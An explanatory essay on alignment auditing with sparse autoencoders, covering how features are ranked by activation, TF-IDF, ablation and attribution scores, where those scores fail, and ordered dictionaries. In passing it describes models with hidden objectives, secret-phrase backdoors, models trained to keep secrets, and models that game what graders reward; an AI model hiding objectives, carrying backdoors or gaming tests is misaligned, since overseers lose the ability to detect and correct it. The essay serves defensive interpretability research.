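# Auditing a language model by its top-ranked sparse autoencoder features

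## Sparse dictionaries and the case for reading only a few features

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on a language model's internal activity to break that activity into separate parts called features. Many features match something a person can name. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found one feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and another for errors in computer code. The full set of features a sparse autoencoder learns is called its dictionary, and for a large model it can contain millions of features.

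Safety researchers use these dictionaries to audit models. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) defines an alignment audit as a systematic investigation into whether a model is pursuing a hidden objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) use the term more broadly in *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models with planted faults, to mean any search for hidden or unintended behaviour. Behavioural tests can miss such behaviour, because a model that has learned what its graders reward may do well for the wrong reason. An auditor with a dictionary therefore looks inside the model for features that are active while it does something odd, and checks whether any of them represents a suspicious concept. There are far too many features to check them all, so the auditor ranks them by some score and reads only those at the top.

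### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these lists, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's output. The numbers in the middle are the model's activations (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). We can treat each list as a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

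In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result back. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathcal{F}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $\mathcal{F}_\ell$ is whatever that layer computes. The vector at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) traces the name "residual stream" to this adding. For an auditor the useful consequence is that one reading, taken halfway up the stack, contains the contributions of every earlier layer. Templeton and colleagues fitted their autoencoders to the middle layer partly for this reason, and partly because they expected abstract concepts to show up there. Anything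 the later layers work out is of course missing from such a reading.

The individual numbers in the stream are close to meaningless to a human reader, and single neurons are only slightly easier to interpret, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents concepts as directions in activation space and fits in more directions than the space has dimensions by making them nearly perpendicular. If that's right, researchers need to read these directions instead of neurons, and have to recover them from data. Templeton and colleagues say they are fairly persuaded of the hypothesis, but that nobody has tested it very thoroughly.

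### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $x$ be the activation vector for one token, with $d$ entries, and let $n$ be the number of features in the dictionary, usually much larger than $d$. The network has two halves. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

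$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder turns $x$ into $n$ numbers, one per feature. ReLU sets every negative number to zero, so entry $z_i$ is either zero (feature $i$ is inactive on this token) or positive (feature $i$ is active, with that strength). Each feature also has a decoder direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ that is the same for every token. The decoder reconstructs $x$ as $\hat{x}$, the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$.

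Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term, the reconstruction loss, is the squared distance between the real vector and the rebuilt one. The other term, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of all the activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without the penalty, the network could memorise its inputs and separate nothing. Too heavy a penalty makes the reconstruction worse. The loss has no term for concepts, deception, or whether a person can understand the result. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the loss is a proxy for interpretability and that they had no ground truth to check it against.

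Gao and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, the company behind the GPT models, dropped the penalty and imposed sparsity directly. Their encoder is

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

where TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. The decoder stays as it was, and the loss shrinks to the reconstruction term alone. This lets the researcher choose the number of active features outright, where the older method requires trial and error with $\lambda$. It also removes a side effect of the penalty, which pushes every activation towards zero, including those that ought to be large.

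### K active features, N features to read

"Top" now has two meanings that are easy to confuse. $K$ is the number of features the autoencoder allows to be active on a single token. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), for instance, used $K = 64$ for a dictionary of GPT-4o. Dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty have no fixed $K$, but the average number of active features per token can still be measured, and it was below 300 in Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. $N$ is the number of features from a ranked list that the auditor chooses to examine. The auditor can change $N$ just by reading more or fewer features, while changing $K$ normally means training a new dictionary.

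Even a small $K$ can produce a long list of features, because the limit applies to each token separately. A passage of 1,000 tokens at $K = 64$ yields 64,000 feature activations. Many are the same features recurring, but there are still far too many to review by eye. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports thousands to millions of feature activations for even short transcripts, and adds that many of the features are "boring" for safety purposes because they track syntax or particular words. To get a short list, the auditor needs a single score for each feature, such as its average activation or its attribution, an estimate of how much it changes the output.

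Published values of $N$ vary a good deal. Sheshadri and colleagues took the 50 strongest features at each token of 50 general-purpose prompts, then discarded the positions where those features had no common theme. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) ranked features from most amplified to most suppressed by harmful training and classified the 200 at each end by hand. Most were unrelated to alignment. About 30 per model went on to a steering test, in which the researcher adds or removes a feature's direction while the model writes and checks whether its behaviour changes.

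Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, started with a dictionary of 2.1 million features for GPT-4o. They ranked the features by how much their activation rose after the model had learned to give bad advice. They kept the top 1,000, steered with each, and chose 10 to study closely. The cut to 1,000 removed more than 99.9% of the dictionary before any steering experiments.

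### Labels and the cost of reading everything

The features in a dictionary have index numbers but no names. Researchers usually label a feature by collecting texts that activate it and having a language model describe what the texts share. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, recorded activations over 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens with the activating words marked, and had it write a short description. Another method uses no input texts. It compares the feature's decoder direction with the audited model's output vector for each word in the vocabulary and lists the words the feature promotes. This helps when the texts that activate a feature have no obvious theme. Paulo and colleagues found one such feature that made the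 model produce words related to reputation.

Labels go wrong in fairly predictable ways. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written only from the excerpts that activate a feature most strongly are clear but miss what the feature does at lower activations, while labels written from the whole range can be too vague to use. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a feature labelled as technology and troubleshooting whose main trigger was informal French. In that study, an AI agent proposed rival labels and tested them on new prompts. The revised label beat the one-shot label for 64% to 83% of features, depending on which model did the labelling.

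The count of 2.1 million features is modest. Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-feature dictionary on GPT-4, and the largest of the three that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million. Dead features, which never activate over a sample of 10 million tokens, made up 7% of the GPT-4 dictionary and about 65% of the Claude one, leaving roughly 15 million and 12 million live features. Spending one minute on each of the 12 million would take a person 200,000 hours, or about a hundred years of full-time work, for one layer of one model.

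Automatic labelling is cheap by comparison. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2, a small early model, would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Paulo and colleagues later put the cost at $200 per million features, at which rate labelling the live features in Anthropic's dictionary would cost about $2,400. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) reports similar costs of about $0.0002 per feature with GPT-4o-mini and $0.003 with GPT-4o. Better labels cost more. The agent of Marin-Llobet and Ferrando writes 24 test prompts for each rival label, runs them all through the model, and revises the labels in up to four rounds per feature. Checking labels also costs more than writing them. When Paulo and colleagues had Llama judge from the label alone which excerpts would activate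 a feature, it cost $588 per 100,000 features, about thirty times as much as writing the labels.

Labels are now cheap enough that an auditor could label every feature and have a language model pull out each label that mentions deception. I doubt this would settle much, given Templeton and colleagues' own results.

Templeton and colleagues found features for lying, power-seeking and biological weapons in a model already on sale, and they warned against reading much into it. A model trained on a broad sample of human writing will have features for betrayal because that writing contains many stories about it. The auditor wants to know which features are involved in the particular behavior being audited. A ranking over well-chosen prompts is supposed to identify them and save time. Running experiments across a whole dictionary is also much harder than labelling it. Measuring the effect of switching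 features off takes a separate run of the model for every active feature at every position, so even an auditor with a complete set of labels has to decide which features to test. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando call knowing where to look a central bottleneck.

### Two inferences and four premises

At the end of all this the auditor has $N$ labelled features and wants to conclude something about the model. There are two conclusions on offer. One is an alarm: a worrying feature ranks high, so the model has the problem. The other is an all-clear: nothing worrying ranks high, so the model does not have it. Both assume that the labels are accurate, which is a condition on reading any feature at all, ranked or unranked. Beyond that, they draw on four premises about the list:

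1. The score tracks effect on behaviour.
2. The leading features account for most of the behaviour.
3. Another dictionary, trained on the same model, would give the same list.
4. Whatever matters to the audit is in the dictionary and near the top.

The alarm depends most on whether the score measures how much a feature affects the model's output. If a feature can rank high just because the prompt mentions its topic, a deception feature near the top may mean only that the prompt mentioned deception. The effect also has to be on the behaviour that worries the auditor. Templeton and colleagues ranked features by their estimated contribution to the word "cannot" in Claude's reply to a question about making methamphetamine. The top feature responded to harmful content in general, including texts about drugs, violence and credit-card theft. Although its label looks alarming, the feature was helping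 to produce a refusal.

Raising an alarm also requires agreement between dictionaries, but only on the worrying feature, which should turn up again even if the rest of the list changes. This agreement matters less once steering has shown that the feature's direction changes the behaviour, because steering tests the model itself. The other two premises aren't needed. A single feature that causes a model to deceive its users is a finding even if the top 100 features together explain very little, and an auditor who has already found that feature doesn't need a guarantee that the dictionary is complete.

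An all-clear is justified only if all four conditions hold. If a feature's score does not track its effect, the harmful feature may be at rank 40,000. If the top features account for only a small part of the behaviour, the problem may lie in the part nobody examined. If a second dictionary would put different features at the top, it may be luck that the first list contained nothing harmful.

The premise that everything relevant is in the dictionary and near the top is separate from the one about accounting for most of the behaviour, because a list can satisfy one and fail the other. Suppose the top 100 features account for 95% of what a model does on the audit prompts, but the model also has a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that only a secret phrase triggers. If none of the prompts contains the phrase, the backdoor's feature never activates and its score is zero. The dictionary may also have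 no such feature. Whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, belongs to no feature, so it won't be on the list for any $N$.

An auditor can also check an alarm more easily than an all-clear, because only an alarm comes with a specific feature to test. The auditor can steer the model with that feature and read more of the texts that activate it, and so find out fairly quickly whether the alarm was false.

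## Scores used to rank the features of a trained dictionary

The features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder come in no particular order, so a feature's index doesn't indicate its importance. The decoder adds up the directions of the active features, so shuffling the dictionary changes neither the reconstructions nor the training loss, as long as each feature's encoder weights stay with its decoder direction. Special training can give a dictionary an order, but otherwise the auditor has to rank the features afterwards, using one of several scores.

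An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A user asks for help with a contract, and the model declines while praising the user's good judgement. The auditor finds five active features:

| Feature | Activation | Firing rate | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position marker | 20 | 100% | 0 |
| Comma | 12 | 60% | 0.01 |
| Law | 8 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Refusal | 3 | 0.4% | 0.30 |
| Flattery | 1.5 | 0.1% | 0.50 |

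Activation is the feature's average strength over this prompt. The firing rate is the share of tokens in ordinary text on which the feature is active. The gradient is the rate at which the log-probability of the model's reply rises as the feature gets stronger.

### Activation and firing rate

The cheapest score is activation itself. The auditor runs the model once over the prompt, applies the encoder, and gets a value for every feature at every token. Averaging over a set of tokens $S$ gives the mean activation

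$$\bar z_i = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} z_{i,t}$$

and taking the largest value gives the peak activation. In the example the position marker and the comma feature come first, which tells the auditor nothing about the refusal or the praise.

Activations are also only comparable between features if all decoder directions have the same length. Doubling a feature's activation while halving the length of its decoder direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but could move the feature far up the ranking. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, multiply each activation by the length of its decoder direction, so this rescaling does not change the result.

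Firing rate is a poor ranking by itself, since one end of the list fills up with punctuation and the other with features that hardly ever activate. It works better as a discount on activation. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, adapted a formula called TF-IDF from text search, where a word counts as typical of a document if it is common there and rare elsewhere. Their score multiplies the mean activation $\bar z_i$, taken over whichever tokens the auditor selects, by a penalty for being common:

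$$\text{score}_i = \bar z_i \,\log\frac{1}{d_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's density, meaning its firing rate across a large body of text. The position marker is always active, so its density is 1, the logarithm of its density is zero, and it drops to the bottom of the ranking. With natural logarithms, law scores 24.0, refusal 16.6, flattery 10.4 and the comma feature 6.1, so law and refusal are now the top two.

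The densities have to come from a large sample, but only once per dictionary. Cywiński and colleagues took them from Neuronpedia, a public site for feature data, or computed them over 2 million tokens of web text. A sample of that size gives only a rough density for a very rare feature. This is tolerable because the score uses the logarithm of the density, so a factor-of-two error in the flattery feature's density would change its score by about 10%.

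Counting texts instead of tokens makes a bigger difference. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, define the activation rate as the percentage of texts in which a feature is active on at least one token. If the refusal feature's 0.4% of tokens were scattered at random, about 86% of 500-token texts would contain at least one of them. The feature would then count as common, and the logarithm would remove most of its score.

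### Differences between two sets of texts

An auditor who has examples with and without the suspect behaviour can look for features that distinguish them. The simplest score is the difference between a feature's mean activations on the two sets. Wang and colleagues used a difference of this kind to compare a model before and after harmful training.

Plain subtraction has trouble when one set produces stronger activations across the board, because then every active feature appears to differ. *ESSI* (2026), a method for finding concepts in image models, compares shares instead. Let $\mu_i(P)$ be feature $i$'s mean activation on the examples of interest and $\mu_i(Q)$ its mean on the others. The score is

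$$s_i = \frac{\mu_i(P)}{\sum_j \mu_j(P) + \delta} - \frac{\mu_i(Q)}{\sum_j \mu_j(Q) + \delta}$$

with a small constant $\delta$ to prevent division by zero. Each fraction is the feature's share of all the activation in its set, so a uniform doubling in one set makes practically no difference.

Other scores count how often a feature is active and ignore how strongly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses the ratio

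$$\text{FreqRatio}_i = \frac{\text{freq}_i^{R} + \epsilon}{\text{freq}_i^{NR} + \epsilon}$$

where the two frequencies are the shares of reasoning and non-reasoning texts in which the feature's peak activation exceeds a threshold, and $\epsilon = 0.01$. Without $\epsilon$, a feature that appeared in one reasoning text and no others would have an infinite score. The correction costs something, though. A feature present in 1% of the reasoning texts and none of the rest gets a ratio of 2, while one present in 50% and 5% gets 8.5. An auditor hunting for a rare behaviour may well care more about the feature with the ratio of 2.

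Kerrigan and colleagues rank features by a model's mistakes. Their example model sorts news articles into four topics. For each feature, they collect the articles that activate it and compute, for example, the percentage that the model labels as business news when the true topic is science. Their tool also displays the feature's activation rate, which is useful because a feature active in only two articles, both misclassified, would score 100%.

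All of these scores need sorted or labelled examples and one run of the model per text. They measure which features are active when the behaviour occurs, and computing them doesn't require changing anything inside the model.

### Ablation effect

Ablation does change something. The auditor removes a feature and measures what happens to the output. Let $m$ be some number read from the output, such as the log-probability of the model's reply, let $x$ be the activation vector, and let $w_i$ be feature $i$'s decoder direction. Written as a drop in $m$, the ablation effect is

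$$\Delta_i = m(x) - m(x - z_i w_i)$$

The last term uses the vector with only feature $i$'s contribution removed. A positive $\Delta_i$ means that the feature supported the reply.

Researchers differ on what "everything else" includes. Guo and colleagues leave in the part of $x$ that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, instead run the model on the reconstruction $\hat x$ and score a feature by how much the next-token loss rises when they set that feature to zero in $\hat x$. The two procedures can give the same feature different scores because the later layers start from different vectors.

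Zero is also only one possible replacement value. The position marker is never zero in normal use, and if it is always at 20, replacing it with its average changes nothing. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) often takes the replacement from a matching prompt. The researchers run the model on "The teacher" and "The teachers", give a feature in the first run its value from the second, and measure how far the model's prediction shifts from "is" towards "are". This isolates the features that handle singular and plural, but it requires two prompts that differ in only one respect. When they have only one input, they set the feature to zero.

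Ablation is slow because it requires a separate run for every activation. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Averaging the effect over many prompts multiplies the number of runs.

### Attribution

Attribution estimates all the ablation effects at once. It relies on the first-order Taylor expansion, which treats a function as a straight line near the point where we know its slope. For a small change $\delta$ in the activation vector,

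$$m(x + \delta) \approx m(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla m(x)$$

where the gradient $\nabla m(x)$ holds the slope of $m$ in every direction. Removing feature $i$ is the change $\delta = -z_i w_i$. Substituting this gives

$$m(x - z_i w_i) \approx m(x) - z_i\,\big(w_i \cdot \nabla m(x)\big)$$

and so

$$\Delta_i \approx z_i\,\big(w_i \cdot \nabla m(x)\big)$$

The estimate is the feature's activation $z_i$ multiplied by the component of the gradient $\nabla m(x)$ along the feature's direction. If the replacement value is a baseline $b_i$ instead of zero, $z_i - b_i$ replaces $z_i$. The gradient is the same for every feature, so it can be computed in one backward pass, and each feature then requires only a multiplication. When the baseline comes from a second prompt, the whole calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many features there are.

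In the invented example, the attribution scores are 0.90 for refusal, 0.75 for flattery, 0.40 for law, 0.12 for comma and 0 for the position marker. An auditor with time to read only two features could therefore reach different conclusions about the model depending on the score used. The top two features are the position marker and comma by activation, law and refusal by the TF-IDF-style score, and refusal and flattery by attribution. Flattery, the feature that might worry the auditor, makes the top two only under attribution.

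Ranking by the gradient alone would give another order. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) explain in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that ranking by the gradient selects the features that could change a reply most, including inactive ones. Attribution requires a feature to be both influential and active, so it suits an auditor who wants to know what produced a particular reply. Someone looking for a feature to steer with may prefer the gradient.

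Working at OpenAI with dictionaries of about 2 million features, Dupre la Tour and Mossing use a slightly different version. They measure the loss on a completion, which rises when a helpful feature disappears, and use the average activation vector $\bar x$ as the baseline. With $g_t$ as the gradient of the loss at token $t$, their score is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot w_i)\,\big((x_t - \bar x)\cdot w_i\big)$$

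One attribution score uses the overlap between the activation vector and the feature's direction instead of the encoder's output, so a feature that the encoder set to zero can still receive a score. The method then computes the attribution for two completions of the same prompt, one with the unwanted behaviour and one without, and takes the difference, which tends to cancel whatever the two completions have in common.

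To get gradients for the feature activations themselves, a researcher has to put the autoencoder into the model without disturbing it. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) does this by replacing $x$ with

$$\tilde x = x + \hat x - \mathrm{sg}(\hat x)$$

where sg, for "stop gradient", tells the software to treat its contents as a constant in the backward pass. The two copies of $\hat x$ cancel, so the model's output is exactly what it was before, but gradients can now flow through the features.

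### When the approximation fails

Attribution estimates a feature's effect with a linear approximation, which is accurate only for small changes. Guo and colleagues tested how small by adding feature directions at increasing strengths. When the added amount matched a feature's highest observed activation, attribution predicted the direction of the effect in nearly all cases. At five times that amount, most predictions were off by more than half. Ablating a feature never changes it by more than its own activation, so attribution should be more reliable for ablation, although some features' effects become nonlinear at much smaller changes.

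Saturation is the clearest case of attribution underestimating a feature's effect. Suppose the probability of a refusal follows an S-shaped curve, $1/(1 + e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the refusal feature's activation. At $z = 10$ the probability is 0.99995 and the curve is almost flat, so small changes in the activation barely affect the probability. Attribution therefore predicts a drop of only about 0.0005 if the auditor removes the feature, but the real drop is 0.5. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends integrating along a path to deal with saturation. This method, called integrated gradients, measures the slope at several points between the actual value and the baseline, and here it would recover the true drop if the points were close enough together. Marks and colleagues used ten points in a model with 70 million parameters, after finding that ordinary attribution was accurate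 for most features but too low in the earliest layers.

Effects that cancel cause a less obvious failure. A feature can raise the probability of a reply directly and lower it through a later layer. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. If a 10% error changes the indirect effect to −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues found such errors in practice. To correct for them, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. This disrupts the cancellation but requires as many backward passes as the model has layers.

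Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, offer a way to spot bad estimates without running the ablation. The largest term that attribution leaves out is usually the second-order one, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $m$. They divide its size by the size of the original estimate $\hat\Delta$:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

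A value well below 1 means the estimate is probably sound, and a value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. The curvature term takes one extra backward pass to compute, and adding it to the estimate removes most of the error when the change is small. Zhang and Wang also showed that the correction has to use the curvature of the whole downstream network. Correcting a neuron's score with the curvature of its own activation function produced errors above 750%, larger than those of the uncorrected score. Their method works in principle for sparse autoencoder features, but they left the encoder's additional curvature to later research.

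In a TopK dictionary, changing a feature in an early layer can alter which later features make it into the top $K$. The standard calculation of effects between layers' features assumes that this selection stays fixed. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), changes in the selection accounted for most of the change in the features' activations.

For an auditor, ranking a feature too low is a worse error than ranking it too high. If attribution ranks a feature too high, actually ablating it will expose the mistake, and Kramár and colleagues recommend checking the top candidates this way. But nobody will ablate a feature that saturation or cancellation has pushed far down the list, so these failures mainly weaken an audit's conclusion that nothing is wrong.

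### Probe weights and SHAP values

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained one to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using 32,768 features of GPT-2 Small. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight $v_i$ and adds up the results. An auditor can rank features by the size of their weights, and this requires only labelling the examples and fitting the probe. But a weight measures the effect per unit of activation, so a feature that is almost never active can still have a large weight.

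SHAP values take the activation into account. They come from game theory, and give each feature its average contribution to the prediction over all the orders in which one could reveal the features. This is expensive to compute in general, but for a linear probe it reduces to

$$\phi_i = v_i\,(z_i - \bar z_i)$$

where $\bar z_i$ is the feature's average over a set of background examples. Integrated gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline, give the same formula. If all three methods agree on a linear probe, that's just algebra. When Xie and Al-Moubayed replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, the correlations between the three rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. A ranking by the network's input weights had almost no correlation with any of them.

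Both kinds of score describe the probe. A feature may help the probe recognise a negative review even if the language model doesn't use that feature when it writes.

### Tokens, prompts and averages

The list of top-ranked features depends on which tokens are included as well as on the score. Cywiński and colleagues chose different tokens for each of three kinds of model that they had trained to keep a secret. They used the control tokens that open the assistant's turn for a model hiding a word, the tokens of the instruction for a model that followed an encoded instruction, and the first-person pronouns in the user's prompt for a model that concealed the user's gender. The pronouns are a sensible choice only if the auditor already suspects that the secret concerns the user.

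The first token of a text needs particular care because some models produce enormous activations on it. In Llama 3.1 8B, Delisle and Tan found that a single direction accounted for 97% of the variance in the activations, and that leaving out the first token reduced this to 3%. Looking only at the last token can miss a feature's effect. In three of the four models that Guo and colleagues studied, a last-token probe missed a noticeable estimated effect for about a third of the selected features, nearly always because the feature was never active on that token.

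Timing matters in the same way for models that control robots. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) ranks the same features by their average activation over a whole task, by their average activation near recurring events, and by how closely changes in their activation coincide with those events. A feature that is strongly active all the time can rank first by the task-long average but score zero on the third measure, which subtracts the feature's average activation before comparing.

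After choosing the tokens, the auditor has to combine each feature's values on them into a single score. Suppose the refusal feature has a value of 3 on each of ten tokens, while the flattery feature reaches 15 on one token and is inactive on the other nine. Their means are 3 and 1.5 and their maximums are 3 and 15, so the two scores rank them in opposite orders. With the maximum, one unusual token can decide a feature's rank. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, compromise by using the 0.99 quantile, the value that only 1% of tokens exceed. This favours features with large attributions on many tokens, but it gives a score of zero to any feature active on fewer than 1% of them.

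An attribution score also depends on whether activations and gradients are multiplied before or after averaging over tokens. If a feature has an activation of 10 on one token in a hundred, with a gradient of 1 on that token and both values 0 elsewhere, multiplying first and then averaging gives 0.1. Multiplying the average activation by the average gradient gives 0.001. The example with five features used averages for simplicity, but a real audit should multiply token by token.

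### Signs, single prompts and filters

Attributions can be negative. A feature that pushes towards refusal on half the prompts and away from it on the other half may average out to zero, so Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging over prompts. The resulting list does not distinguish features that promote the behaviour from features that suppress it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing keep the sign because they are looking for features that make a bad completion more likely. Features that make it less likely then end up at the bottom of the list, where an auditor who reads only the top will not see them.

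Averaging over prompts also favours features that matter a little everywhere. A feature with an attribution of 50 on one prompt and zero on 1,999 others has an average of 0.025. Ranking separately for each prompt would catch it but leave the auditor with 2,000 lists. Conversely, Xie and Al-Moubayed note that features at the top of a global ranking are often inactive in any given sentence, where removing them would do nothing.

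Finally, researchers usually filter the features before anyone reads them. Sheshadri and colleagues ranked features by activation, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 discard those it classified as low-level or syntactic. In the invented example, this would remove the position marker and the comma feature and leave the law and refusal features ranked highest, the same two that the TF-IDF-style score picks. For one of their three kinds of model, Cywiński and colleagues dropped features with activations below 3, which would remove the flattery feature, whose activation is 1.5.

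Xie and Al-Moubayed kept only features that were active in at least 5% of their validation examples and had a non-zero weight in the linear probe. This left 116 of the 32,768 features for most of their comparisons. The 5% threshold is reasonable for film reviews, because sentiment is so common in them. In the invented example, the same threshold would remove both the refusal and flattery features before ranking.

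## Dictionaries trained to have an order

A researcher can train the dictionary so that feature 1 matters more than feature 1,000, instead of scoring features after training. An auditor could then read the features in order and stop when time ran out. How useful this order is depends on what "matters more" means in the training loss.

### Principal components and nested dropout

Principal component analysis (PCA) gives the standard example of an ordered set of directions. It finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. For any length $\ell$, a reader who keeps only the first $\ell$ components has the $\ell$ directions that reconstruct the data with the smallest squared error.

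A plain linear autoencoder loses the order. With $\ell$ units it finds the same $\ell$-dimensional space as PCA, but the encoder can mix the units in any way that the decoder can undo, and the reconstruction is equally good. Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014), in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, restored the order by changing the training. At each step they draw a random number $\ell$, set every unit after the first $\ell$ to zero, and have the network reconstruct its input from what is left. With $z_i$ as the activation of unit $i$ and $w_i$ as its decoder direction, the truncated reconstruction is

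$$\hat x_\ell = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{i=1}^{\ell} z_i\,w_i$$

and the loss is the average error over all the possible cuts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{n} p_\ell\,\lVert x - \hat x_\ell \rVert_2^2$$

Here $p_\ell$ is the probability of drawing $\ell$. Unit 1 is included in every draw and is sometimes the only unit used to reconstruct the input, while unit $n$ is included only when all the others are.

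Rippel and colleagues proved that if every $p_\ell$ is above zero and the decoder directions are perpendicular unit vectors, the only optimum of this loss is the PCA components, in order of variance. PCA minimises every term of the sum at once, so no solution has a lower loss, and any solution with the same loss must also minimise every term. The term for $\ell = 1$ then fixes the first unit, the term for $\ell = 2$ fixes the second, and so on.

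In practice the late units hardly train, because the cut rarely falls late enough to include them. In one of the paper's networks, which had 100 units, the chance of drawing a cut beyond unit 50 was about 0.005. The paper's solution, "unit sweeping", freezes each early unit once it has settled and continues training the rest.

PCA cannot replace a sparse autoencoder, since it has at most $d$ components and nearly all of them are active on every input. The proof does not extend to sparse dictionaries, because their best single feature need not belong to the best pair.

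### Matryoshka dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, applied nested training to sparse dictionaries for a different purpose, which was to prevent absorption. In absorption, a general feature stops responding to some of its cases because narrower features respond to them instead. In a small model trained on children's stories, a 300-feature dictionary had a feature for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In a 1,000-feature dictionary, "Lily" had its own feature, and the corresponding female-words feature no longer responded to it. Training for sparsity encourages this because it favors one active feature over two. The general feature's label would give an auditor no reason to suspect the gap.

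A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, named after the nesting dolls, has a short list $M$ of prefix lengths. Each prefix has to reconstruct the input without help from later features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell \in M} \lVert x - \hat x_\ell \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The last term, a standard addition, keeps features from going dead. For the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues used 65,536 features and the prefixes 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. If the "Lily" feature sits at position 20,000, the first three prefixes have to reconstruct "Lily" without it, so the gap in the general feature would increase their reconstruction error.

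On a test using features for a word's first letter, with an average of 40 active features per token, the Matryoshka dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary dictionary. It needed one feature per letter instead of three. Its reconstruction explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and it took about 50% longer to train.

The resulting order is coarse. Swapping any two features within the first block of 2,048 leaves the loss unchanged, so an auditor who reads the first 100 features gets an arbitrary 100 from that block. The blocks do differ from each other, and features in the earlier ones are active more often. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing new prefix lengths for each training batch, which should make the order finer. This did about as well or slightly worse on their benchmarks, and they kept the fixed prefixes.

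### Every feature its own prefix

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, train ordered sparse autoencoders with the nested dropout loss, allowing a cut at every $\ell$ from 1 to $n$, the finest nesting possible. The only change to the loss is that the activations $z_i$ first pass through TopK, so at most $K$ are non-zero before the cut. Swapping two neighbouring features now generally changes the loss.

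They also give a theorem saying that this loss recovers the true features in the true order. It assumes that:

- every activation vector is an exact sum of at most $K$ features from a true dictionary of $n$, with unit-length directions and non-negative strengths;
- any set of $2K$ directions in the true dictionary is linearly independent, so no vector has two different $K$-feature descriptions;
- the true features are numbered by frequency, starting with the one that is active on the most examples.

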